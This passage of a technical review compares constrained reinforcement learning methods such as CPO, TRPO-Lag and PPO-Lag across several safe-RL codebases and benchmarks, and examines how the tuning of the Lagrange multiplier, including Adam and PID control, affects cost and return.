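| PPO-Lag minus CUP | −46 ± 44 | 0.5 ± 2.3 |
| PPO-Lag minus FOCOPS | −1 ± 29 | −1.0 ± 2.6 |
| PPO-Lag minus P3O | −18 ± 41 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |

The data support TRPO-Lag's lower cost than CPO's but show no detectable difference in return. They also support TRPO-Lag's advantage over PCPO on both measures and PPO-Lag's higher return than P3O's, at least for the one P3O setting that the group ran. PPO-Lag's lower cost than CUP's is borderline, and dividing by four instead of five would widen the margin enough to include zero. The data are not enough to rank PPO-Lag against FOCOPS. If the spreads for the PPO-like methods pool episodes from all five runs, the margins in the last three rows are probably too wide, but correcting them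 would require the individual run scores.

The gap between TRPO-Lag and CPO may not extend beyond these tasks, which use only the Point and Car robots. Over SafePO's 20 level 1 tasks, which include other robots and the Push and Circle tasks, CPO's average cost is only about 2 higher than TRPO-Lag's. The 2019 gap was much larger and appeared with all three robots, so CPO does seem to have a higher cost, but the difference varies greatly with the task and the code.

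All these margins also measure only random variation at fixed settings. Changing the settings can affect results more, and running extra seeds at the same settings would not reveal that effect. On CRAX's Point Push task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's clip range, which limits the relative change in an action's probability, from 30 to 10 per cent. PPO-Lag's return rose from 25.3, half of FOCOPS's default return of 50.3, to 81.2, with its cost still at the limit.

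## The same algorithms in other codebases and other groups' benchmarks

Moving to another group's code changes many settings at once. CPO's scores depend heavily on the codebase, more so than TRPO-Lag's. Even so, CPO has a higher cost than TRPO-Lag on navigation tasks in nearly every codebase where both were tested.

### One algorithm in several codebases

To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues ran four algorithms in both their own code and other groups' code. The ten test tasks were Goal and Button at level 1, each with the Point and Car robots, and the six velocity tasks. The other groups' code was OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, the original FOCOPS program, and RL-Safety-Algorithms by Sven Gronauer, who also made Bullet Safety Gym. They set the cost limit to 25 and used three seeds.

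Ji and colleagues summarize each codebase by the ratio of average return to average cost. This ratio is a poor measure of constrained performance, so the table also gives plain averages over the four navigation tasks, with returns expressed as fractions of PPO's return.

| Algorithm and codebase | Return / cost, ten tasks | Navigation return | Navigation cost | Within the limit (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
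| CPO, SafePO | 0.56 | 0.44 | 38 | 0 |
| CPO, Safety Starter Agents | 0.27 | 0.70 | 70 | 0 |
| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.18 | 62 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lag, SafePO | 0.51 | 0.44 | 27 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.40 | 0.40 | 23 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lag, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 0.26 | 20 | 4 |
| PPO-Lag, SafePO | 0.64 | 0.28 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 0.41 | 0.34 | 18 | 4 |
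| FOCOPS, SafePO | 0.52 | 0.34 | 31 | 1 |
| FOCOPS, original code | 0.39 | 0.71 | 86 | 0 |

CPO's ratio varies by a factor of more than three between codebases, and TRPO-Lag's by less than 1.3. But CPO exceeds the limit on all four navigation tasks in all three codebases, and each time its cost is higher than TRPO-Lag's in the same codebase. Better code roughly halved CPO's average cost, but the average was still above 25.

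CPO has a better record on the velocity tasks. Across the three codebases, it is within the limit in 14 of 18 results, compared with 12 of 18 for TRPO-Lag.

FOCOPS's results depend on the code at least as much as CPO's do. Its original code stays within the limit on all six velocity tasks but has an average cost of 86 on the navigation tasks. A researcher who used that code as a baseline for Goal and Button would have concluded that FOCOPS hardly works there, but SafePO's version suggests that it works better than that.

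The scores on two tasks help explain the averages. Ji and colleagues report the other codebases' scores only in normalised form, so the figures given for them are approximate conversions back to unnormalised scores.

| Algorithm and codebase | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 cost | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, SafePO | 26.2 | 40.7 | 6,486 | 0.2 |
| CPO, Safety Starter Agents | 30.6 | 62 | 460 | 5 |
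| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 15.0 | 31 | 3,280 | 21 |
| TRPO-Lag, SafePO | 27.5 | 27.3 | 6,552 | 59.9 |
| TRPO-Lag, Safety Starter Agents | 23.5 | 26 | 460 | 0.3 |
| TRPO-Lag, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 23.5 | 23 | 6,470 | 20 |

On Humanoid, both algorithms earn about 5 per cent of PPO's return in Safety Starter Agents, and PPO-Lag earns 7 per cent. The three algorithms handle the constraint differently, so they are unlikely to have failed about equally badly by coincidence. The robot probably didn't learn to run in this codebase at the settings used. Part of the codebase's low ratio for CPO therefore has nothing to do with how CPO treats cost.

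SafePO has the best ratio for all four algorithms, but this may be because its developers knew their own settings best. They list those settings but not the ones they used for the other codebases. The comparison is good evidence that implementation affects results, but weaker evidence about which implementation is correct.

### How the code can change CPO

Ji and colleagues report no experiment that changes one detail at a time, so the cause of the gaps is unknown, though some details are much more likely causes than others.

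Implementations of CPO can differ in how they convert units of cost. CPO measures the excess over the cost limit per episode but calculates the slope of the cost from per-step averages, so the program has to convert between the two. The formula in the CPO paper multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A programmer could also argue for multiplying by 1,000, the number of steps in an episode. If the cost is 10 over the limit, the average cost advantage has to reach −0.1 under the first conversion but only −0.01 under the second.

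Rescaling the advantages can have the same effect. Implementations often divide reward advantages by their standard deviation to stabilize training. Doing this to cost advantages too changes their scale, so a CPO update calculated to reduce cost by 10 units may reduce it by 2 or 50.

In the earlier toy case with two parameters, no allowed step could bring a policy 2 units over the limit back within it, so CPO ignored reward and took its recovery step, (−1, 0). If a program mistakenly shrinks that excess to 0.2, the limit appears to be within reach of one step, and CPO instead takes the step (−0.2, 0.98), which goes almost entirely toward increasing reward.

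TRPO-Lag can largely compensate for such an error because λ builds up until the measured cost meets the limit, whereas CPO's weight does not build up this way. This difference may be why TRPO-Lag's results vary much less between codebases than CPO's, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Programs can also differ in the line search, which shortens a proposed step until it passes CPO's checks. GUARD, a benchmark discussed below, allows up to 100 cuts, each to 80 per cent of the previous length. After ten cuts, the step is still 11 per cent of its original length. A program that stopped there and kept the old policy would leave it unchanged in cases where GUARD's still takes a small step. If a policy is already over the limit, a program can require the estimated cost to fall or only forbid it to rise.

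Batch size probably does not explain why SafePO's CPO did better. SafePO uses 20,000 steps per batch, while OpenAI used 30,000 in 2019. If Ji and colleagues kept OpenAI's batch size, SafePO's cost estimates had about 22 per cent more sampling error than theirs, yet its CPO still had the lower cost. The difference in network size could have helped or hurt SafePO's CPO. SafePO uses layers of 64 units for Point and Car, where OpenAI used 256. A larger network can estimate advantages more accurately, but it also gives the policy more ways to depart from CPO's linear approximation.

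SafePO logs the weights that CPO computes at each update and the quantities used to compute them. Comparing these logs with another codebase's logs for the same batch of experience would probably resolve the question of units in an afternoon.

### FSRL's claim about CPO

FSRL's README attributes the 2019 result to OpenAI's implementation and its settings. It says that the Safety Gym implementation of CPO fails to satisfy constraints, and that papers which adopted it may have reported failures for the same reason. It also says that CPO achieves good safety performance on most tasks with suitable settings and FSRL's own implementation.

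The claim is plausible, given how much CPO's scores vary between codebases. But the README gives no scores for CPO and doesn't name the tasks on which CPO stayed within the limit. The front page of FSRL's documentation repeats the claim without figures, and the tuning guide it mentions is only planned.

FSRL supports Safety-Gymnasium, but it installs Bullet Safety Gym by default, and the README's examples are Bullet tasks such as running or circling. According to the documentation, most of FSRL's algorithms solve the running task with the Car robot in two minutes on four processor cores. If "most tasks" means mostly tasks like these, CPO could do well on them and still fail on Goal and Button, where the simulator randomizes the hazards' positions in every episode.

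A fair test would run OpenAI's and FSRL's versions of CPO on the same Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with both sets of settings. Neither FSRL page reports such a comparison. The closest substitute is Ji and colleagues' table, which doesn't include FSRL. It supports the weaker part of the claim, that OpenAI's version makes CPO look worse than it needs to, but not the stronger part, since CPO exceeded the limit on every navigation task in all three codebases.

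All four of FSRL's Lagrangian algorithms use PID control by default, so a tie between CPO and FSRL's TRPOLagrangian would not mean that CPO ties with plain TRPO-Lag.

### GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, contains the largest matched comparison of CPO and TRPO-Lag from outside OpenAI and Peking University. It implements seven safe methods on top of TRPO with the same network and training procedure, so any two of CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lag are matched by design.

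The experiments covered 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. The nine robots include Point, a drone, a walking humanoid and two robot arms. Goal and Push resemble the Safety Gym tasks, except that in Push the robot pushes a ball instead of a box. In Chase the robot follows moving targets, and in Defense it keeps them out of a circle. Each combination has either eight fixed hazards or eight "ghosts", hazards that drift towards the robot. Most runs lasted 6 million steps, but those with the Walker and Ant robots lasted 30 million.

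The cost limit was zero, and CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lag all exceeded it in average final cost in every combination. The useful comparison is therefore how close each came to the limit and what it gave up to get there.

TRPO-Lag has a lower final cost than CPO on 39 of the 45 combinations, and CPO has a higher return on 43. TRPO-Lag also has a lower cost than PCPO on 39. Averaged over all 45, the final cost is 17.2 for unconstrained TRPO, 9.9 for PCPO, 9.2 for CPO and 3.1 for TRPO-Lag. Here are five of the combinations, with return before the slash and cost after it:

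| Task, robot and obstacles | TRPO | TRPO-Lag | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point, 8 ghosts | 26.0 / 6.8 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 26.5 / 2.6 | 26.0 / 3.9 |
| Goal, Walker, 8 ghosts | 63.2 / 9.9 | 33.3 / 2.5 | 60.1 / 9.2 | 43.9 / 9.3 |
| Goal, Arm3, 8 ghosts | 94.7 / 35.7 | 15.5 / 7.5 | 114.9 / 15.2 | 126.4 / 10.2 |
| Goal, Humanoid, 8 hazards | 11.7 / 8.2 | 6.1 / 7.7 | 12.0 / 6.1 | 11.7 / 6.8 |
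| Defense, Walker, 8 hazards | 63.0 / 52.2 | −221.9 / 0.8 | 32.1 / 14.8 | 43.8 / 17.1 |

With Point, the three constrained methods perform almost equally. With Walker and ghosts, TRPO-Lag cuts the cost by three quarters but loses almost half of the return, while CPO barely reduces the cost. PCPO looks best with the three-jointed arm, where its return is eight times TRPO-Lag's and its cost is less than 3 units higher. However, PCPO and CPO both get higher returns there than TRPO, which is unconstrained, and Zhao and colleagues averaged only two seeds, so luck probably played a part.

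CPO beats TRPO-Lag on both return and cost in five combinations: the Humanoid one in the table, one with the six-jointed arm and three with the drone. TRPO-Lag beats CPO on both in one drone combination. In the rest, which algorithm is better depends on how much return a unit of cost is worth.

TRPO-Lag's low returns are partly due to the cost limit of zero. Measured cost can't be negative, so with this limit the plain update can raise λ but never lower it. GUARD's step size for λ is 0.005. On Goal with Point and eight hazards, the average cost over training was about 3.4 per 1,000 steps, so 200 updates would raise λ by about 3.4. With Walker, the average was about 5.3, so 1,000 updates would raise λ by about 27. The penalty keeps growing throughout training, whether or not the robot can reduce the remaining cost any further. With a limit of 25, λ would fall whenever the measured cost was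 below 25.

A limit of 25 would have had little effect on these tasks, though, because unconstrained TRPO already has a cost below 25 in 35 of the 45 combinations.

On the nine Goal tasks with fixed hazards, CPO kept on average 93 per cent of TRPO's return but removed only about 15 per cent of the cost, while TRPO-Lag kept 61 per cent of the return and removed 60 per cent of the cost. CPO's result is surprising because, at a limit of zero, it should put heavy weight on cost at nearly every update, or drop reward and take recovery steps. An implementation that understates CPO's excess cost would produce this pattern, but so would large errors in the cost estimates.

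Zhao and colleagues built GUARD partly on Safety Gym and on Spinning Up, an earlier teaching codebase by Achiam, so their CPO may share details with OpenAI's. They tuned the settings specific to each method, such as the learning rate for λ, but almost all of CPO's settings were shared with other methods. GUARD's results therefore confirm that CPO is less safe than TRPO-Lag in this family of code, but they cannot refute the FSRL developers' claim.

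GUARD's results agree with the Peking University tables on cost, where OmniSafe's TRPO-Lag was also clearly lower than CPO, but differ on return. In OmniSafe the two methods earned about the same return, and on SafePO's AntGoal1 TRPO-Lag earned more than CPO, 20.6 against 15.4, with both within the cost limit of 25. In GUARD's version of Goal with Ant and fixed hazards, CPO earned 60.2 and TRPO-Lag 35.0. The most likely reason for the difference seems to be GUARD's cost limit of zero, under which TRPO-Lag's penalty can never decrease.

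### A benchmark that asks for zero cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also aimed for zero cost in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, but with a different family of algorithms. Five of the six researchers had also written the P3O paper. All their methods build on TD3 and are off-policy, meaning that they learn from stored experience of earlier policies as well as from the current one. The methods do not include CPO or PCPO.

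The baseline most like PPO-Lag is an off-policy Lagrangian method with a single λ. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) is also Lagrangian but trains a network to output a different λ for each state. The team's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), trains the policy with P3O's fixed penalty and then adjusts each action in the direction that lowers expected cost before the robot takes it.

The table gives the return and, after the slash, the percentage of unsafe steps at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

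| Task | TD3, no constraint | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 1,382 / 95.3 | 897 / 27.2 | 979 / 1.1 | 966 / 0.6 |
| Stabilization | 238 / 12.9 | 232 / 0.03 | 214 / 0.02 | 228 / 0.00 |
| PathTracking | 249 / 48.4 | 240 / 5.8 | 218 / 6.3 | 242 / 0.2 |
| SafetyGym-PG | 13.7 / 5.4 | 12.3 / 2.5 | 9.7 / 1.8 | 6.4 / 1.5 |
| PandaPush | 0.16 / 12.6 | 0.77 / 6.3 | 0.92 / 3.5 | 0.96 / 0.2 |
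| SafeDriving | 0.80 / 3.8 | 0.74 / 1.9 | 0.69 / 0.7 | 0.73 / 0.9 |

The Lagrangian method's cost is close to zero only on Stabilization, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. USL has a lower cost on all six tasks. The paper reports 6.28 ± 4.44 on PandaPush for both the Lagrangian method and another baseline, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

Results on the Safety Gym task in which Point drives to a goal among hazards look quite different under the usual CMDP limit of 25, which allows 2.5 per cent unsafe steps. The Lagrangian agent falls just within this limit, with 2.47 per cent unsafe steps and 90 per cent of TD3's return. USL is safer but earns only about half as much, so the Lagrangian method would win this task easily. If the limit were zero, neither agent would be acceptable.

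This Lagrangian baseline may also have been weaker than it had to be. It updates λ from the critic's estimate of future cost on stored experience, not from the cost of recent episodes. FSRL's developers warn that off-policy Lagrangian methods can fail with this kind of update and do well when λ is updated from the current policy's measured cost. If the critic underestimates cost, λ stays too low, and nothing in the update reveals the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also report that their Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the learning rate for λ, and they advise keeping it far below the policy's.

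Even without the correction, USL's penalty stage had fewer unsafe steps and a higher return than the Lagrangian method on both SpeedLimit and PathTracking. It had 5 per cent unsafe steps and a return of 1,016 on SpeedLimit, and 0.5 per cent and 242 on PathTracking. On SpeedLimit, the size of the penalty factor κ also made little difference to the final policies once it was large enough. OmniSafe's P3O, which uses the same kind of penalty, met the cost limit on none of eight navigation tasks. The two results come from different base algorithms, tasks and constraints, so they may both be right, but together they make it hard to dismiss fixed penalties based on OmniSafe's single setting.

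USL won everywhere in its own paper but did much worse in GUARD, where TRPO-Lag had a lower cost on 42 of 45 combinations. This is a reason to be wary of the baselines in papers that introduce new methods, but GUARD's test may also have been unfair to USL. GUARD describes USL only as a correction of the actions, added after a warm-up with plain TRPO. When the original paper tested the correction without the penalty stage, 39 per cent of the steps on SpeedLimit were unsafe.

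### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest independent evidence comes from CRAX, in which Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lag was safe in a larger share of environments than any other baseline and was the only one to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. PPO-Lag also stayed within the limit most often in SafePO. The CRAX result fits less well with SafePO's level 2 tasks, on which FOCOPS did slightly better than PPO-Lag in direct comparison. Both findings can hold, because a cautious method may meet every limit and still earn less reward than a rival that also meets it. Most of the CRAX baselines build on PPO, so the study is better evidence of how PPO-Lag compares with other first-order methods than of how it compares with CPO.

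*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests CPO, TRPO-Lag, P3O, FOCOPS and several other methods on a set of operations research problems, but it uses OmniSafe's implementations. Its experiments can show whether a ranking carries over from robots to planning problems, but not whether OmniSafe implements CPO or P3O well.

Two method papers from 2026 disagree about how well the older baselines keep to cost limits on Safety-Gymnasium. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO and RCPO had fairly high returns on four tasks but costs close to or above the limit, and that its additional Lagrangian baselines also stayed above the limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) finds that CPO and PPO-Lag generally satisfied a limit of 25, though their costs varied more around it than those of the paper's own method. Each paper proposes a rival to both CPO and the Lagrangian methods, so neither team had an obvious reason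 to favour one baseline over the other, but both had a reason to be content with baselines that looked unsteady. *SteinGate* also labels RCPO a variant of CPO, although it is a Lagrangian method, so readers who rely on that label would count a Lagrangian result as evidence against CPO.

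## Experiments that vary how the Lagrange multiplier is tuned

A few experiments isolate the effect of the multiplier settings by varying only those and keeping the rest of the code fixed, which comparisons between codebases cannot do. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that on four navigation tasks, a multiplier learned at a common default rate did at least as well as the best of about 25 fixed penalties. On one of those tasks, a PID-controlled multiplier with badly chosen gains never brought the cost down to the limit.

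### The settings and their defaults

A Lagrangian method adds several settings to those of PPO or TRPO. The user chooses the starting value of the multiplier λ, its learning rate, and the optimiser that turns the measured excess cost into an update to λ. A PID version replaces the single learning rate with three gains. The user also chooses how to scale the combined advantage, A_R − λA_C. A baseline is well tuned if someone has tried several values of these settings and kept those that give the highest return within the cost limit.

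A large λ makes the combined advantage large too, which can change the policy too much. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ. Reward and cost then have weights of 0.5 each when λ is 1, 0.2 and 0.8 when λ is 4, and 0.1 and 0.9 when λ is 9. The division keeps the ratio of the two weights the same, but equal changes in λ now have unequal effects on the weights. Going from 0 to 1 moves half of the total weight to cost, while going from 8 to 9 moves about 1 per cent of it.

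The table gives the defaults of two codebases and the settings of the 2020 PID study.

| Code | Rule for λ | Starting λ | Rate or gains | Divided by 1 + λ? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO, PPO-Lag | Adam | 0.001 | 0.035 | yes | 25 |
| FSRL, PPOLagrangian | PID | no separate setting | 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 | yes | 10 |
| Stooke and colleagues | PID | 0 | K_I varied; K_P mostly 0, 0.25 or 1 | yes | 25 to 200 |

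The FSRL gains are in the order K_P, K_I, K_D. If the cost stays 25 above the limit, the proportional term immediately contributes 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 to λ, while the integral term adds 0.0125 per update. SafePO's λ needs 36 updates to reach 1.25. So the penalty in "PPO-Lagrangian at default settings" can react immediately or build up over hundreds of thousands of steps, depending on the implementation.

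According to OmniSafe's documentation, the method is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, learning rate and optimiser, which are separate settings, and different tasks need different values.

Reward normalisation affects multiplier tuning because it changes how large λ has to be. The Safe Policy Optimization documentation reports that normalising observations consistently helped, but normalising rewards did not always help, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks.

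### How Adam changes the update

With plain gradient steps, λ changes in proportion to the excess cost. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If the excess stays constant, this ratio is 1, so each step equals the learning rate regardless of the size of the excess.

At SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, λ therefore rises by about 0.035 per update under any steady violation. Starting from 0.001, it reaches 1 after 29 updates, or 580,000 environment steps at 20,000 steps per update. The next table compares this with plain gradient steps at the same learning rate.

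| Steady cost (limit 25) | Adam: change in λ per update | Adam: updates until λ reaches 1 | Plain gradient: change in λ per update | Plain gradient: updates until λ reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 0.035 | 29 | 0.0875 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 29 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 125 | 0.035 | 29 | 3.5 | 1 |

Adam prevents a sudden huge penalty when the cost is far over the limit, but it also raises the multiplier no faster for a serious violation than for a trivial one. The delay is longer for tasks that need a larger multiplier. Reaching a λ of 5 takes 143 updates, more than a quarter of a standard run of 10 million steps.

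Adam's running average also makes λ slower to change direction. Suppose the cost is 50 for the first 29 updates and then drops to 20, which is below the limit. Plain gradient steps would start lowering λ at once. With Adam's usual smoothing constants (0.9 and 0.999), the old violations still dominate the average, and λ keeps rising for another 16 updates, from about 1.02 to 1.22. The penalty therefore peaks more than 300,000 steps after the cost fell below the limit. This delay adds to the oscillation that the plain update already produces, and a researcher who reads only the formula in a paper would not expect it.

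### The 2020 PID study

The PID study by Stooke and colleagues presents a new method, but it is mainly a tuning experiment. They used PPO on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with 50, and DoggoButton1 with 200. The policy network had a memory component, and each update used 13,312 steps of experience. On every task, they varied the integral gain K_I, which is the learning rate in the plain Lagrangian method, over several orders of magnitude, and repeated this with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. They ran each setting four times.

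Without the proportional term, increasing K_I on DoggoGoal2 made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. On DoggoButton1 with K_I at 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. This may explain the lower return, because at many updates the agent was learning almost entirely from cost and so made less progress on the task.

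Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate values of K_I and kept returns high. Stooke and colleagues measured safety during training by summing the excess over the limit across all updates. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1; above that, the integral term dominated. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control also achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the plain method did not reach at any K_I tested.

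This comparison is fairer than most because the plain method was tried with a whole range of learning rates. However, it measures violations during training rather than those of the final policy. *Saute RL* provides a useful check with its Car Goal results, which were also measured during training. PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lag have the same average return there, 2.91. PID-Lagrangian has the lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its costliest 1 per cent of episodes have costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lag.

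The derivative term had a narrower use. On DoggoButton1, it removed the initial overshoot from both the plain and the proportional versions and slowed the rise in cost near the limit. The slower rise helps an operator who wants a warning before the cost reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues ran no experiments with CPO. They claim a new state of the art on Safety Gym by comparison with the 2019 benchmark, which used different networks and a cost limit of 25 throughout. The PID study used limits of 50 to 200 for Doggo, so it does not show that better control of λ would have made the 2019 Lagrangian Doggo agents succeed.

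The same paper also addresses reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to be 10 times as large to balance reward against cost. The earlier shortcut gains 1.1 in reward for one unit of cost, so the penalty outweighs the gain once λ exceeds 1.1, which takes 32 updates under SafePO's rule. With tenfold rewards, λ has to exceed 11, which takes 315 updates, or 6.3 million steps, most of a standard run.

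Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by

β = length of the reward gradient / length of the cost gradient,

so that reward and cost pull equally hard when λ is 1. On PointGoal1 they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, the training curves differed dramatically, and with β they were nearly identical.

### Fixed and learned multipliers

Spoor and colleagues tested how much performance an agent loses when λ is learned during training rather than fixed at its best value. They used OmniSafe's PPO-Lag on Circle, Goal, Button and Push at level 1 with the Point robot. For each task, they trained agents with λ fixed at about 25 different values, ranging from 0 to a maximum between 2 and 8 that depended on the task. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over ten seeds and the last 5 per cent of training. They then plotted return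 and cost against λ and took the value at which the cost curve crosses 25 as the best fixed multiplier, λ*.

The best λ differed between tasks, and returns fell as λ rose above it. The best λ did not consistently increase with task difficulty. It rose from Circle to Goal to Button, then dropped for Push, which the paper ranks as the hardest of the four.

A learned multiplier, starting at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, matched the return and cost of training with λ fixed at λ* on Circle and Goal. On Button and Push, it achieved a higher return. This is surprising because, in theory, a policy trained at λ* should solve the constrained problem, so no policy within the cost limit should achieve a higher return.

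Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeds. An agent trained with a learned λ first pursues reward almost freely, then corrects its behaviour to meet the limit. With a fixed λ*, the full penalty applies from the start, when the agent is still unskilled and earns little reward, and it improves more gradually. Starting λ low therefore leads to more violations early in training but a better final policy on the harder tasks. On Push, however, the training curves had not fully levelled off, so the learned multiplier's advantage there may partly reflect faster learning rather than a better final policy.

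Spoor and colleagues found that return on these tasks rises almost linearly with the cost allowed, which may also explain why a fixed λ is so hard to choose. Suppose the best return at cost C is 5 + 0.2C, for costs from 0 to 50. The penalised objective is then 5 + (0.2 − λ)C, which is highest at a cost of 50 when λ is 0.19 and at a cost of 0 when λ is 0.21. When λ is exactly 0.2, all costs are equally good, so no fixed penalty singles out a cost of 25. A learned multiplier can still hold the cost near 25 by moving up and down around 0.2. The measured trade-offs are not perfectly linear, but the closer they are to a line, the more a small error in λ matters.

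The first version of the study did not rescale the gradients. A revised version applies the correction of Stooke and colleagues, adds four velocity tasks and tests a second cost limit. If rescaling made tasks comparable, λ* would be close to 1 everywhere. These are the values that Spoor and colleagues found:

| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | λ* at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
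| Point Goal, level 1 | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Point Button, level 1 | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Point Push, level 1 | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper velocity | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d velocity | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant velocity | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At a limit of 25, six of the eight λ* values lie between 0.7 and 1.7, so rescaling may help, but λ* is still about six times as high on Button as on Push. A stricter limit raises λ* on every task and triples it on Push. Starting from SafePO's initial value of 0.001, Adam would take 228 updates to raise λ to 7.95, which is nearly half of a 10-million-step run. Default settings that work at a limit of 25 may therefore raise λ too slowly at a limit of 10.

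The best fixed value may also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. In a preliminary test on Circle with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with the off-policy algorithm SAC (Soft Actor-Critic). The trade-off between return and cost had a different shape and was worse than PPO-Lag's.

### PID control with small gains

Spoor and colleagues also compared the learned multiplier with a PID-controlled one on the first four tasks, using six seeds. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to 0. The next table gives the highest return reached during training while the cost was below the limit, and the share of time steps over the limit after the agent first reached that limit.

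| Task | Learned λ: best return | Learned λ: time over limit | PID: best return | PID: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control made λ steadier, but it improved both measures only on Circle and Push. The paper concludes that PID control doesn't solve the stability problem, because stability still depends on the choice of gains, and that it isn't a plug-and-play replacement.

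The PID version probably failed on Goal because λ rose too slowly. With K_I at 0.0001 and the cost 25 above the limit, λ grows by 0.0025 per update. At that rate it would need about 800 updates, or 16 million steps, to reach 2, and it would take longer in practice because the excess shrinks as the penalty takes effect. The paper gives the learned multiplier's learning rate, 0.035, but not its optimiser. At the same excess, the learned multiplier would move 14 times as fast as the PID version if the code used Adam, and 350 times as fast if it used plain gradient steps.

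The proportional term was also too small to add much damping. Because K_P equals K_I, the proportional term contributes only as much as one extra update of the integral term. In the 2020 study K_P was 0.25 or 1, which is 2,500 or 10,000 times as large. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings, but even if that applied to the controller, their proportional gains would still be at least 250 times as large. The two studies hardly conflict, since the 2020 study found that a strong proportional term helps over a wide range of K_I, and the 2025 study found that a very weak and slow controller does not help reliably. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of gains.

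The measures in the table also need careful interpretation. An agent whose cost hovers around the limit will normally exceed it nearly half of the time, as agents with the learned multiplier did on Circle and Goal. A figure of 2.2 per cent means the cost stayed mostly below the limit, which can happen with or without oscillation. Choosing the best moment of each run tends to favour the less steady method, because larger swings produce more extreme peaks.

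### Gains in other 2026 experiments

Several 2026 papers on competing update rules also report that PID control is hard to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* varied only the derivative gain, on Push and Button with the Car robot, as its 2026 sensitivity test records:

| K_D | Push: average cost | Push: return | Button: average cost | Button: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
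| 1 | 35.3 | −1.37 | 114.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 46.8 | −2.26 | 68.3 | −1.89 |
| 0.01 | 34.7 | 0.15 | 89.7 | −0.69 |

On Push, a fourth K_D value, 0.001, gave an average cost of 121.5. A K_D of 0.1 gave the lowest cost on Button but the third-lowest of four on Push. Costs do not rise or fall steadily with K_D on either task, and the results include no measure of spread, so chance may account for part of the pattern. Because none of these agents earned a useful return, the test shows how differently a PID method can fail but provides little evidence of how sensitive a working one is to K_D.

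*LOCU* (2026) tested PID gains on a task with several constraints, each with its own multiplier, over a range similar to the 2020 study's. Only gains in a narrow range, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. The paper suggests that the robustness found with one constraint weakens when several multipliers act on the same policy. This is plausible because a policy change that lowers one cost can raise another, but the finding does not apply directly to the benchmarks with a single cost.

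*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why computing the best λ at each update, with the policy held fixed, does not avoid the need for tuning. The part of the objective that depends on λ is λ(d − c), where d is the cost limit and c is the policy's average cost. This is linear in λ, so its minimum is at 0 if c is below the limit and at the largest allowed λ if c is above it. The exact answer therefore switches between no penalty and the maximum penalty, even when the cost estimate is perfect. The paper adds a quadratic term to make λ respond gradually, but the strength of that term then determines how sharply λ reacts, much as a learning rate does.

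All these papers propose alternatives to PID control, so their teams had a reason to present it as fragile. The 2020 team had the opposite incentive and tuned the PID gains by hand to show how easy that was.

### Tuning compared with the gaps between methods

Bad multiplier settings can change a result by more than the choice of method does. On OmniSafe's navigation tasks, CPO's average cost was about 11 higher than TRPO-Lag's. Changing one PID gain moved the average cost on Car Push by 87, and very small gains kept an agent on Point Goal from ever reaching the cost limit. An unlucky choice of settings could easily make a Lagrangian baseline look worse than CPO.

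There is less evidence that careful tuning improves much on a sensible default. The 2025 study used one rate for the learned multiplier on all four tasks, and the multiplier still matched or beat fixed values chosen separately for each task. PID control changed the best return by 2 per cent on Circle and by about 20 per cent on Button and Push, lowering it on one of those two and raising it on the other. Other settings may matter more, as PPO's clip range did in CRAX.

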